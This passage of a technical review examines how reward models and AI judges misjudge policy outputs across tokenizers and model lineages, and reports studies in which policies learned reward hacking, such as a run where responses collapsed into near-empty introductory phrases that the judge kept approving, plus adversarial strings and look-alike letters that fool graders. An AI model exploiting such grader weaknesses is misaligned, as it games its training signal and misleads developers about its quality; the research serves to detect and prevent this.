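The cleanest comparison used the same reward model to train two policies. The first received each reward at the end of its sentence, and it won 55.8% of comparisons against the second, which received the combined score at the end of the response. After an adjustment for length, it won 53.4%. Against a policy trained with an ordinary whole-response reward model, the figures were 58.5% and 51.4%, so much of that advantage may come from length. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model's scores at each sentence end lost 76.5% of comparisons with the first policy. Reward models trained only on complete responses apparently judge unfinished ones poorly, and aligning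 their scores with the right tokens can't fix that.

Both the policy and the reward model were Llama 3 models, so these gains don't measure the effect of a tokenizer mismatch. The placement rule uses only character positions, so it should work for any pair of tokenizers.

### Guiding a policy through the grader's embeddings

Aligning two tokenizations of a text requires the text to exist already. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) work with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in gradually instead of writing from left to right. Before filling a blank, their method, EntRGi, calculates how changing the policy's probabilities for that blank would affect the reward, then shifts the probabilities to raise the reward.

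For this, the reward model has to accept a mixture of possible tokens as input. The mixture is the average of the grader's *embeddings* $E_k$ (the vectors in its first layer, one per token), weighted by the policy's probabilities $q_k$:

$$e=\sum_k q_k E_k$$

Reward models are not trained on such mixtures of token embeddings, and their scores become less reliable as the mixture moves away from any real token. EntRGi therefore relies mostly on the mixture where the policy is confident and on the embedding of one sampled token where the policy is uncertain.

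The sum requires a grader embedding for every token in the policy's vocabulary. For the diffusion model LLaDA 8B, 55% of the vocabulary had no counterpart in Qwen3's, and 45% had none in Llama 3.2's. Tejaswi and colleagues set the missing embeddings to zero, so only matched tokens contribute to the gradient.

A zero vector can still distort the policy's choices, however. Suppose a blank has two candidates with a probability of 0.5 each, and the grader's vocabulary contains only one of them. When the gradient raises or lowers the probability of the known candidate, the other's must move the opposite way, however good or bad it is. Once the policy fills a blank with an unmatched token, the reward model processes a zero vector in that place for the rest of the guidance. Matched tokens can also form unusual input. A grader's vocabulary might contain both "un" and "happiness" even though its tokenizer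 would never split "unhappiness" there. The damage is probably smaller than one would expect from the percentages, because common words are more likely to have a counterpart than rare ones.

The mismatch did little harm during guidance, judging by the reward model's own scores. With a Qwen3 0.6B reward model and prompts from RewardBench 2, EntRGi raised LLaDA's best score among four responses from 1.77 to 2.80. It raised the same score for Dream 7B, a diffusion model that the paper treats as sharing the reward model's vocabulary, from 2.29 to 3.07. The mismatch may have mattered more in training. Training the policies on their own guided responses beat standard reinforcement learning by at most 0.52 points for LLaDA and 0.90 for Dream. But the policies differ in more than their tokenizers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the mismatch.

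A more serious gap is that all of LLaDA's results are proxy rewards. For Dream, Tejaswi and colleagues also had an outside judge rate outputs from 1 to 5. With the 0.6B reward model and RM-Bench prompts, increasing the number of gradient steps from one to five raised the proxy reward from 4.37 to 4.67 but lowered the judge's rating from 4.05 to 3.99. The drop is small but consistent with over-optimization. Without similar ratings for LLaDA, we can't tell whether the zero vectors make this worse.

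### Exploiting misplaced credit

None of these five studies tests whether a policy can learn to exploit misplaced credit. *CAST* comes closest by shuffling its weights, and it finds that misplaced credit can cancel the gains from training. But random errors don't favor any particular behavior, and a policy can exploit the token alignment only if some habit consistently earns extra credit without improving the text.

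The formulas do create incentives of this kind, and the clearest is an incentive to split words in unusual ways. In the earlier example, the policy could write "unhappiness" as a single token with a log-probability of −2.81, or as two tokens with a total of −3.91. A grader that reads the text gives both versions −2.1. If the word forms its own block, CAST's formula gives the single token a credit of 0.71 and the less likely pair a credit of 1.81.

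Comparing rewards position by position can have a similar effect. If the other responses average −1.0 at both positions, "unhappiness" is 1.1 below average as one token, but as two tokens it is 0.2 above average at the first position and 0.3 below at the second. Averaging the grader's log-probabilities creates the opposite incentive, because a long token then receives the average penalty of the pieces it covers instead of their sum. These incentives follow from the arithmetic, and no one has shown that policies learn to exploit them in practice.

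The policy could also exploit text that goes unscored. The overlap method never directly penalizes whitespace-only tokens, and chunks that the software discards receive neither reward nor penalty. CAST's extra KL penalty partly compensates for the discarded chunks. Gorbett and Shirazi set the KL penalty to zero, so they lacked this protection. They saw no collapse into text that merely suits the grader, but they trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts and warn that longer training might produce it.

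Some of their examples show a weakness of rewarding likely words. Before training, one Qwen policy answered a question about Australia's capital with a single correct sentence. After training, it added the false claims that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. Better token alignment wouldn't prevent this, because the errors come from the probabilities the grader assigns to statements, not from which token gets the credit.

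Developers can monitor the alignment separately by logging the number of policy tokens per character, the share of whitespace, and the grader's score for the whole response. If the per-token rewards and the number of tokens per character rise together while the whole-response score stays flat, the extra reward probably comes from the alignment rule rather than from better text.

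## How tokenization and surface form change a grader's score

Two responses with the same meaning can get different scores because they differ in spelling, spacing, layout or word choice. These differences change the tokens that the grader processes, and graders learn in training to score some forms higher than others. A policy from another model family may therefore write in a style that the grader scores too high or too low.

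### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete record of such preferences. The researchers had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The four models built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000 tokens, and the six built on Meta's Llama 3 series each scored about 128,000. Nine of the ten ranked in the top 20 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

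A 2B Gemma reward model ranked "LOVE" highest, closely followed by "felicity" and "wonder". A 3B Llama reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked tokens included words for violence, slurs and some names of social groups, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of program code.

The models' lowest-ranked tokens differ partly because their vocabularies differ. Sixteen of the Llama model's 20 lowest tokens are code fragments, but the number falls to eight when the ranking includes only tokens found in both vocabularies. Words for violence, disease and social groups take most of the other places. "Freedom" and "love" stay at the top of their lists, so the top-ranked tokens don't depend on which tokens each vocabulary includes.

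The models also ranked about 7,500 people, things and ideas that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average between two reward models was 0.55, so they put a little over three quarters of the pairs in the same order. The average between reward models and the website's visitors was 0.29. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

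Reward models with the same base model ranked the single tokens more alike, but similar ranks on RewardBench predicted agreement much better. In the best-fitting regression, the coefficients were 0.05 for a shared base model and 0.69 for similar RewardBench rank. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the Gemma models are mostly larger than the Llama models. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, and no Llama model has more than 8 billion.

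Many words appear twice in a vocabulary, once with a leading space and once without. The space hardly affected the top scores. The 2B Gemma model gave the two versions of "love" 4.344 and 4.312, and both versions of "Love" 4.281. Its published scores in this range move in steps of about 0.03, so the two scores for "love" are one step apart. The standard chat templates of both families trim spaces at the start and end of a message, so if the researchers passed the tokens as text, both versions may have reached the model as the same input.

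Capital letters mattered more. The 3B Llama model gave "LOVE" a score of 3.250, "Love" 2.672 and "love" 2.281. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between "LOVE" and "love" predicts that a labeler would choose "LOVE" about 72% of the time.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data more strictly. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, and compared them only on words in both vocabularies. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps and then persisted. Before any reward training, the two language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words.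 In further runs, making the gap small took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more.

### Rarely trained tokens

Developers usually train a tokenizer separately from the model and on less data, so its vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in the model's pretraining data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents methods for automatically finding these under-trained or "glitch" tokens, which can cause a language model to hallucinate or produce garbled text. A reward model built from such a model inherits the tokens' poorly trained vectors, and tens of thousands of preference comparisons are unlikely to correct many of them. The reward model could therefore plausibly give arbitrary scores to text containing these tokens, but no one seems to have measured this directly.

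One 8B Llama 3 reward model gave very high scores to some absurd single-token answers to the "greatest thing" question. The special token that marks the end of a text ranked second among all single-token answers, and three names from programming libraries made the top 20. None of the four is in Gemma's vocabulary. They aren't necessarily under-trained, since both end markers and library names can be common in training data.

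Reward models tend to score common words higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues compared ten models' scores with how often words occur in English. Common words scored higher in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". After they adjusted for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A rare word is therefore more likely to be scored too low than too high. Exceptions include "sonder", a word coined in 2012 that ranked near the top for the 2B Gemma model.

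Strings that a reward model overrates are easy to find with access to its weights. The researchers used the model's gradients to swap tokens in short answers until the score stopped rising. For the 2B Gemma model, this produced two- and three-token answers with scores above 9, compared with about 4.6 for the best single tokens. Many of the high-scoring strings were ungrammatical and contained stray formatting marks. A policy in training has no access to these gradients and can only try strings it already sometimes writes.

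### Rewording and reformatting

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested changes closer to what policies write. They altered RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then measured how often seven reward models and three judges still preferred the better response. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for three graders developed by Skywork.

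| Change | Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model, Gemma 2 27B | Judge, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neighboring letters swapped | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| Random letters inserted | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Look-alike letters | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Math answer formats swapped | 23 | 19 | 15 |

Extra spaces around punctuation change many tokens, but none of the ten graders lost more than about two points because of them. A different token sequence is therefore not harmful in itself. Replacing letters with look-alikes, such as a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic "е", is invisible to a reader but breaks familiar words into unusual pieces. Most graders lost between 20 and 39 points from this change, leaving some barely better than chance.

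Typos hurt the Gemma reward model much more than the Llama one. Their tokenizers may be part of the reason, but the models also differ in size and pretraining.

In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct response always has its answer in a box, and the wrong one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the 8B Llama reward model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Its scores had apparently depended on the layout as well as the mathematics, and rare tokens had nothing to do with the drop.

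GRPO cancels any penalty that all responses to a prompt share, so a grader's sensitivity to layout affects training only when the policy uses several layouts. If some responses to a prompt use a box and others a heading, the grader may favor the boxed responses over the correct ones. Benchmark rank is a poor guide to which grader will avoid this, because the reward model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

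Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. With $s$ as the human score, they minimized the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha=10$. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, the average drop fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and the gain extended to changes that the training data didn't include. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell too, from 70.6% to 66.4%. When the new reward model chose the best of 64 responses, its choices beat those of a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge in those comparisons was the same Llama 3 70B model that had written the paraphrases, so a human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

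### Near-empty responses that win approval

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that would introduce a solution, which the judge kept rewarding.

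The researchers then tried ten near-empty responses, some just punctuation or a blank space, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5 72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Qwen2.5 7B accepted only 12.6%, far less than the 72B version, while Llama 3 8B accepted 76.9%, nearly as much as the 70B version.

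Wording affected whether the grader accepted a response even when the response contained no answer. Four of the ten responses were the same one-word heading in different languages. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B accepted the English and Chinese versions almost 70% of the time, the Spanish one 31% and the Japanese one 25%.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it compared only the response and the reference answer, cut the 72B judge's false-positive rate on grade-school math from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable and raised the 7B judge's average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

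Training worked better. A 7B Qwen2.5 judge trained on 160,000 ordinary graded responses accepted 1.1% of the near-empty responses on average, though it accepted one of them 11.5% of the time on one set of questions. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 training examples, each just the first sentence of a solution, labeled as wrong. The average acceptance rate fell to 0.1% and the highest to 2.9%, and agreement with human graders barely changed.

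### When a policy finds the weakness

A weakness in the grader affects training only if the policy produces a response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that developers can make before training. They define a pattern's *exposure* as the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind in one training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times \hat p\times \text{FPR}$$

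Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in their runs), $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. If the policy writes a pattern in 3% of its responses and the judge accepts 40% of those, the exposure is about 3.1. If the policy writes a pattern in only 0.1% of its responses and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is 0.23. The first pattern is the greater danger, although the judge is much better at rejecting it.

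Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of degenerate response, but only 19 of 174,760 responses from their policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, matched any of them. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by degenerate ones. They made three starting policies this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. They then trained these policies with GRPO against seven judges in 33 runs, which gave 462 combinations of run and pattern. Three more runs without planted patterns served as controls.

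A policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The false-positive rate alone reached 93.7%, so exposure is only modestly better at predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. It is most useful for predicting which pattern a policy will exploit first. In six further runs, the researchers planted two patterns so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and exposure was correct every time.

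Whether a policy learned to exploit a judge depended on how often it produced the patterns the judge accepted. One judge accepted some patterns on more than 60% of problems, and the policies with planted patterns exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A policy without planted patterns, trained against the same judge, produced degenerate responses 5 times in 76,800 samples and never exploited the judge.

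A policy can collapse even when no one plants a pattern, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' run. Policies often begin a solution with an introductory phrase, so they only need to stop early to turn a normal response into a near-empty one. The control result comes from one small policy trained for 300 steps.

Difficulty mattered as well. All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, where an accepted empty response may be the only rewarded one in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of

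$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

That is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, which are typical values for the hard and easy problems.

Exposure predicts only the first weakness that a policy exploits. Once one pattern fills most responses, a second pattern can replace it if the judge accepts the second more often and the policy still sometimes produces it. Measuring the starting frequencies took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run, so it is practical to repeat the measurement during training.

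### Whether a different tokenizer helps

Switching to a grader with a different tokenizer changes the false-positive rates but not how often the starting policy writes each pattern. Exploitation becomes easier if the new grader overrates something the policy often writes, and harder if it overrates only things the policy rarely writes.

The argument against using a different tokenizer for the grader is that it may misjudge symbols the policy often writes. A policy may produce an emoji or an unusual symbol as a single token, while the grader's tokenizer splits it into several rarely trained pieces. If the grader overrates the result, the error can affect training often from the first step, because the policy already writes such symbols. The drop in accuracy with look-alike letters makes such errors plausible. The argument is weaker for ordinary text, because retokenization gives the grader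 its usual tokens. Unfamiliar layout or phrasing can still cause errors, but those habits come from the policy's training data rather than its tokenizer.

The argument for a mismatch is that a different vocabulary may keep the policy from producing the grader's odd tokens. It is most convincing for special tokens, such as the end marker that ranked second for the 8B Llama reward model, because a policy with another vocabulary can't generate that token directly. But the policy could still spell out the marker's name in ordinary characters, and many tokenizers convert such text back into the special token unless the software prevents it.

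Ordinary tokens offer less protection, because a Gemma policy can write a library name as several tokens that Llama's tokenizer then encodes as one. Needing more tokens doesn't necessarily make the name less likely, since the rest may be almost certain once the policy has written the first.

A tokenizer mismatch could even increase the risk from under-trained tokens. A policy that shares the grader's vocabulary and pretraining has rarely had to predict these tokens, so it seldom writes them. A policy with another tokenizer may have learned the same string as a sequence of common tokens. The grader's tokenizer would then merge that string into the single token that the grader handles badly.

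None of these experiments separates the tokenizer from the model family. Christian and colleagues (2026) compared Llama and Gemma reward models on shared words, which removes differences in vocabulary content, but the base models still differ in tokenizer, pretraining data and architecture. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeats the rewording tests on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, but it compares training methods on each base model. At least five of the seven judges in Lyu and colleagues' study are Qwen models or derived from them, as is the policy.

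That study does show that judges with the same tokenizer can behave very differently. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another. It was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted one degenerate pattern on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture twice on the same text with different tokenizers, turn both models into reward models with the same preference data, and train one policy against each. Small models would be enough for a first test.

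## Reward models trained from a different starting model than the policy

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a tokenizer, an architecture and a base model, and differ only in post-training. When researchers trained a Tülu policy against reward models built on each, the Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores but produced worse policies.

### Seventeen reward models for one policy

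The benchmark was RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built from 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, math and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The team then ran PPO from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a checkpoint trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy. Each was trained on the Tülu preference dataset (270,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o), the Skywork preference dataset (80,000 comparisons selected from existing collections), or both. The prompts for PPO came from the Tülu dataset.

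In the table, the PPO column gives the policy's average score on nine tests at its best checkpoint. The best-of-16 column gives the average score on seven tests when the reward model only selects among the untrained policy's responses, so scores in the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
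| Tülu 3 8B RL | both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | both | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
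| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

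The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 8B DPO, trained with DPO instead, scores 60.3. The first nine reward models brought the policy to about that level, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but the top one barely improved the policy. A reward model deliberately trained on flipped labels did as well as the best of them.

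Some of these runs differ only in the reward model's starting point. With one pass over the Tülu data and the same learning rate, two reward models built on Tülu 3 8B SFT led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and one built on Llama Instruct led to 56.4. With both datasets and the same settings, a Tülu-based reward model led to 60.4, and two Llama-based ones led to 54.5 and 55.8. Starting from Llama Instruct instead of Tülu therefore lowered scores by about 3 to 6 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because repeated runs with the same listed settings differ by at most 1.3 points, but the finding rests on one policy and three Llama-based reward models.

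A reward model's starting weights don't have to match the policy's exactly. Tülu 3 8B RL is two training stages past the policy, and reward models built on it worked as well as those built on the policy's own checkpoint. Only the reward models built on Meta's separate branch did badly.

Malik and colleagues identify a second cause of poor results, a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used for PPO. Their evidence is the last two rows, where the starting model matches but the reward model was trained only on Skywork data. This effect is less certain, because the run with settings comparable to the matched runs ended at 58.5, only 1 to 2 points below them. The Tülu data also includes responses written by Tülu 3 8B SFT, so the Skywork-only reward models may have done worse because they weren't trained on the policy's writing.

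The ranking reverses under best-of-16 selection, where the three Llama-based reward models selected better responses than any of the other 14. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results correlated at 0.87, partly because the sample covered a wide range of scores and very weak reward models are easy to tell from strong ones. Still, the Llama-based reward models could clearly rank the Tülu policy's initial responses, and problems appeared only when the policy began to learn from their scores.

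### Unfamiliar responses

A reward model may misjudge responses that don't resemble its training data. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained a Qwen3 8B policy with reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trained policy had a win rate of 26.8% when the reward model had learned from comparisons of the policy's own responses, and 22.4% when it had learned from responses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The policy's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, was also lower in the second case, at 0.280 compared with 0.304.

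Using both kinds of responses raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed at 0.303. GPT-4.1 both labeled the comparisons and judged the final win rates, so the extra data may have trained the reward model to predict GPT-4.1's preferences rather than answer quality.

Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the drop on the Tülu policy. All three Llama-based reward models were trained on the Tülu data, which contains the starting policy's responses, and the best-of-16 results confirm that they could rank such responses. The policy's writing changes during PPO, but it also changes when the reward model is Tülu-based. Unfamiliarity would explain the drop only if Llama-based reward models score the changed responses less accurately than Tülu-based ones do, which is possible but untested.

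### Scores that are too close together

Best-of-16 depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*. For a policy $\pi$ and prompt $x$, it is

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses. They prove a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. Other things being equal, the bound grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$ as the variance (averaged over the training prompts) shrinks. It applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy.

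The same reward model can produce rewards with high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose a reward model scores a good response 0.9 and a bad one 0.1 if Llama Instruct wrote them, but 0.52 and 0.48 if Tülu wrote them. If each policy writes good and bad responses equally often, the reward variance is 0.16 for Llama and 0.0004 for Tülu. The reward model orders both pairs correctly, so it would do equally well at best-of-16. But the variance is 400 times smaller for Tülu, so the minimum training time is about 7.4 times longer.

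The KL penalty also limits how far the policy can improve. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the odds of writing the good response instead of the bad one by

$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Malik and colleagues used a weight of 0.05. With a gap of 0.04, the odds rise by a factor of 2.2, which takes the share of good responses from 50% to 69%. With a gap of 0.8, the factor is almost nine million, and bad responses all but disappear. A smaller penalty should therefore help if low variance is the problem. The team also ran the mismatched reward models with a weight of 0.0325, and they still fell behind. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because in the example the change would raise the share of good responses only to 77%.

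Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8B Pythia policy, with an existing reward model providing the gold reward. They trained five reward models on data in which the share of prompts paired with the policy's own responses ranged from 0% to 100%. They also made an artificial reward model that ranked responses exactly as the gold reward did but gave them similar scores. Despite its perfect accuracy, the artificial model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation means little, since the artificial model was designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

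Training on the policy's own responses increased the variance from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but it reduced accuracy on other models' responses from 76.2% to 63.0%. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked the least useful of the five reward models first.

High variance can also speed up learning in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, two of them built on Gemma. The best reward model for raising the gold reward depended on the policy. An inaccurate Gemma reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the gold reward. The tokenizer, family and size varied together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lineage.

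Low variance fits the Tülu results well because it explains how a reward model can be good at selection but poor at training. Calculating the variance of each reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses would test this explanation without any training. A second test would be to repeat the runs with the original version of GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 would then have as much effect as scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so if low variance is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should lose much of their disadvantage.

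### Different knowledge

Meta's researchers argued for matching the two models because a reward model that lacks the policy's knowledge might reward invented facts. That explanation doesn't fit well here, since both models got most of their knowledge from the same pretraining. Among reward models trained only on the Tülu data, the best Llama-based one scored 75.4 on the benchmark's factual questions, compared with 74.3 for the best Tülu-based one. The Llama-based one also led in the other five areas.

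A reward model can share a starting model with the policy and still be only slightly better than chance at judging its responses. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built both from Llama 2 7B, now an old model, and trained them on Stack Exchange questions. When people compared answers from two versions of the policy, the reward model disagreed with them on 35% to 40% of the pairs. Agreement was still about 60% when the starting model was the 13B or 70B version.

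Lu and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the reward model was most likely to mislead the policy. For each prompt $x$, they generated bad or mismatched responses $y_i$ and estimated the danger as

$$\sum_i \pi(y_i\mid x)\,\epsilon(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. Like the exposure measure for judges, this counts an error only to the extent that the policy is likely to write the response. Removing the worst fifth of the prompts improved the trained policies by 4.5%, while removing a random fifth had no significant effect. The method worked best with plausible bad answers written by GPT-4 and worst with adversarial strings, which fooled the reward model reliably but which the policy would almost never write.

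### When a different lineage does no harm

Reward models have also worked with policies from other model families. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, used one 8B Llama 3.1 reward model to train two policies, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a policy's responses with a reference model's. With ordinary GRPO, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 22.7% for Qwen, the unrelated policy, and from 22.9% to 29.5% for Llama, a slightly smaller gain. But Qwen's responses also grew by 36%, compared with 17% for Llama's, and its score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell slightly, so some of its gain may not reflect better answers.

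PPO can also succeed with a reward model trained from a different starting model than the policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model pretrained to recognize differences between policies. A Llama 3.1 policy trained with the 7B version improved by an average of 9.0% across 20 benchmarks. However, POLAR compares each response with a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

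Given these successes, something specific to the PPO setup may have caused the drop on the Tülu policy. PPO implementations often initialize the value function from the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. With a Llama-based reward model, the Tülu policy would then also get a Llama-based value function, whose bad predictions could spoil training even if every reward score were right. Chat templates could also have caused the drop, because Llama Instruct and Tülu mark turns differently. If the PPO code used a different template from the best-of-16 code, the reward model might have received its usual format in only one of the two tests. Repeating the experiment with GRPO would remove the value function, and scoring the same responses with both programs would reveal a template error.

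The published scores don't show whether policies exploited the Llama-based reward models or just failed to learn from them. Malik and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, so a policy that never improved and one that improved briefly before it began reward hacking could both score near 55. A proxy reward that stayed flat during training would mean the reward model's scores gave the policy too little to learn from, while one that kept rising as test results fell would mean the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors.

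### What a reward model keeps from its starting model

A developer who chooses a reward model's starting model for its lineage also gets that model's skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same two datasets from several starting models, and the reward models' math scores tracked the underlying models' math scores. The one built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% in math, compared with 61.7% for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9% for the one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The math section has only 183 problems, so Qwen's lead over the 70B model is about three problems. Its lead over the 8B model is about 18 problems, which is much more convincing.

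Much of this advantage comes from pretraining. Reward models built on the two base models, before any post-training, scored 68.3% for Qwen and 61.2% for Llama. Post-training contributes other skills. Averaged across all six areas, a reward model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9, compared with 68.2 for one built on Tülu 3 8B SFT and 72.8 for one built on Llama Instruct. Post-training can also weaken skills. Safety scores fell from 89.8 with Tülu's SFT checkpoint to about 86 with its two later checkpoints.

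Reward models also give slightly higher scores to writing from their own lineage. Malik and colleagues used groups of reward models to rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Each group ranked responses from its own starting model, or close relatives of it, slightly higher than the other groups did, even when the training data was the same. If every response from the policy receives the same bonus, the bonus has no effect on GRPO. But if a Llama-based reward model gives higher scores to the Tülu responses that sound most like Llama, it could push the policy toward a new style instead of better answers. That would be another way for a difference in lineage to harm training, though no one has tested it.

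Values carry over as well, such as the preference of Llama reward models for words about achievement and of Gemma ones for words about relationships. To trace this to the underlying language models, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, as if it were itself a reward:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

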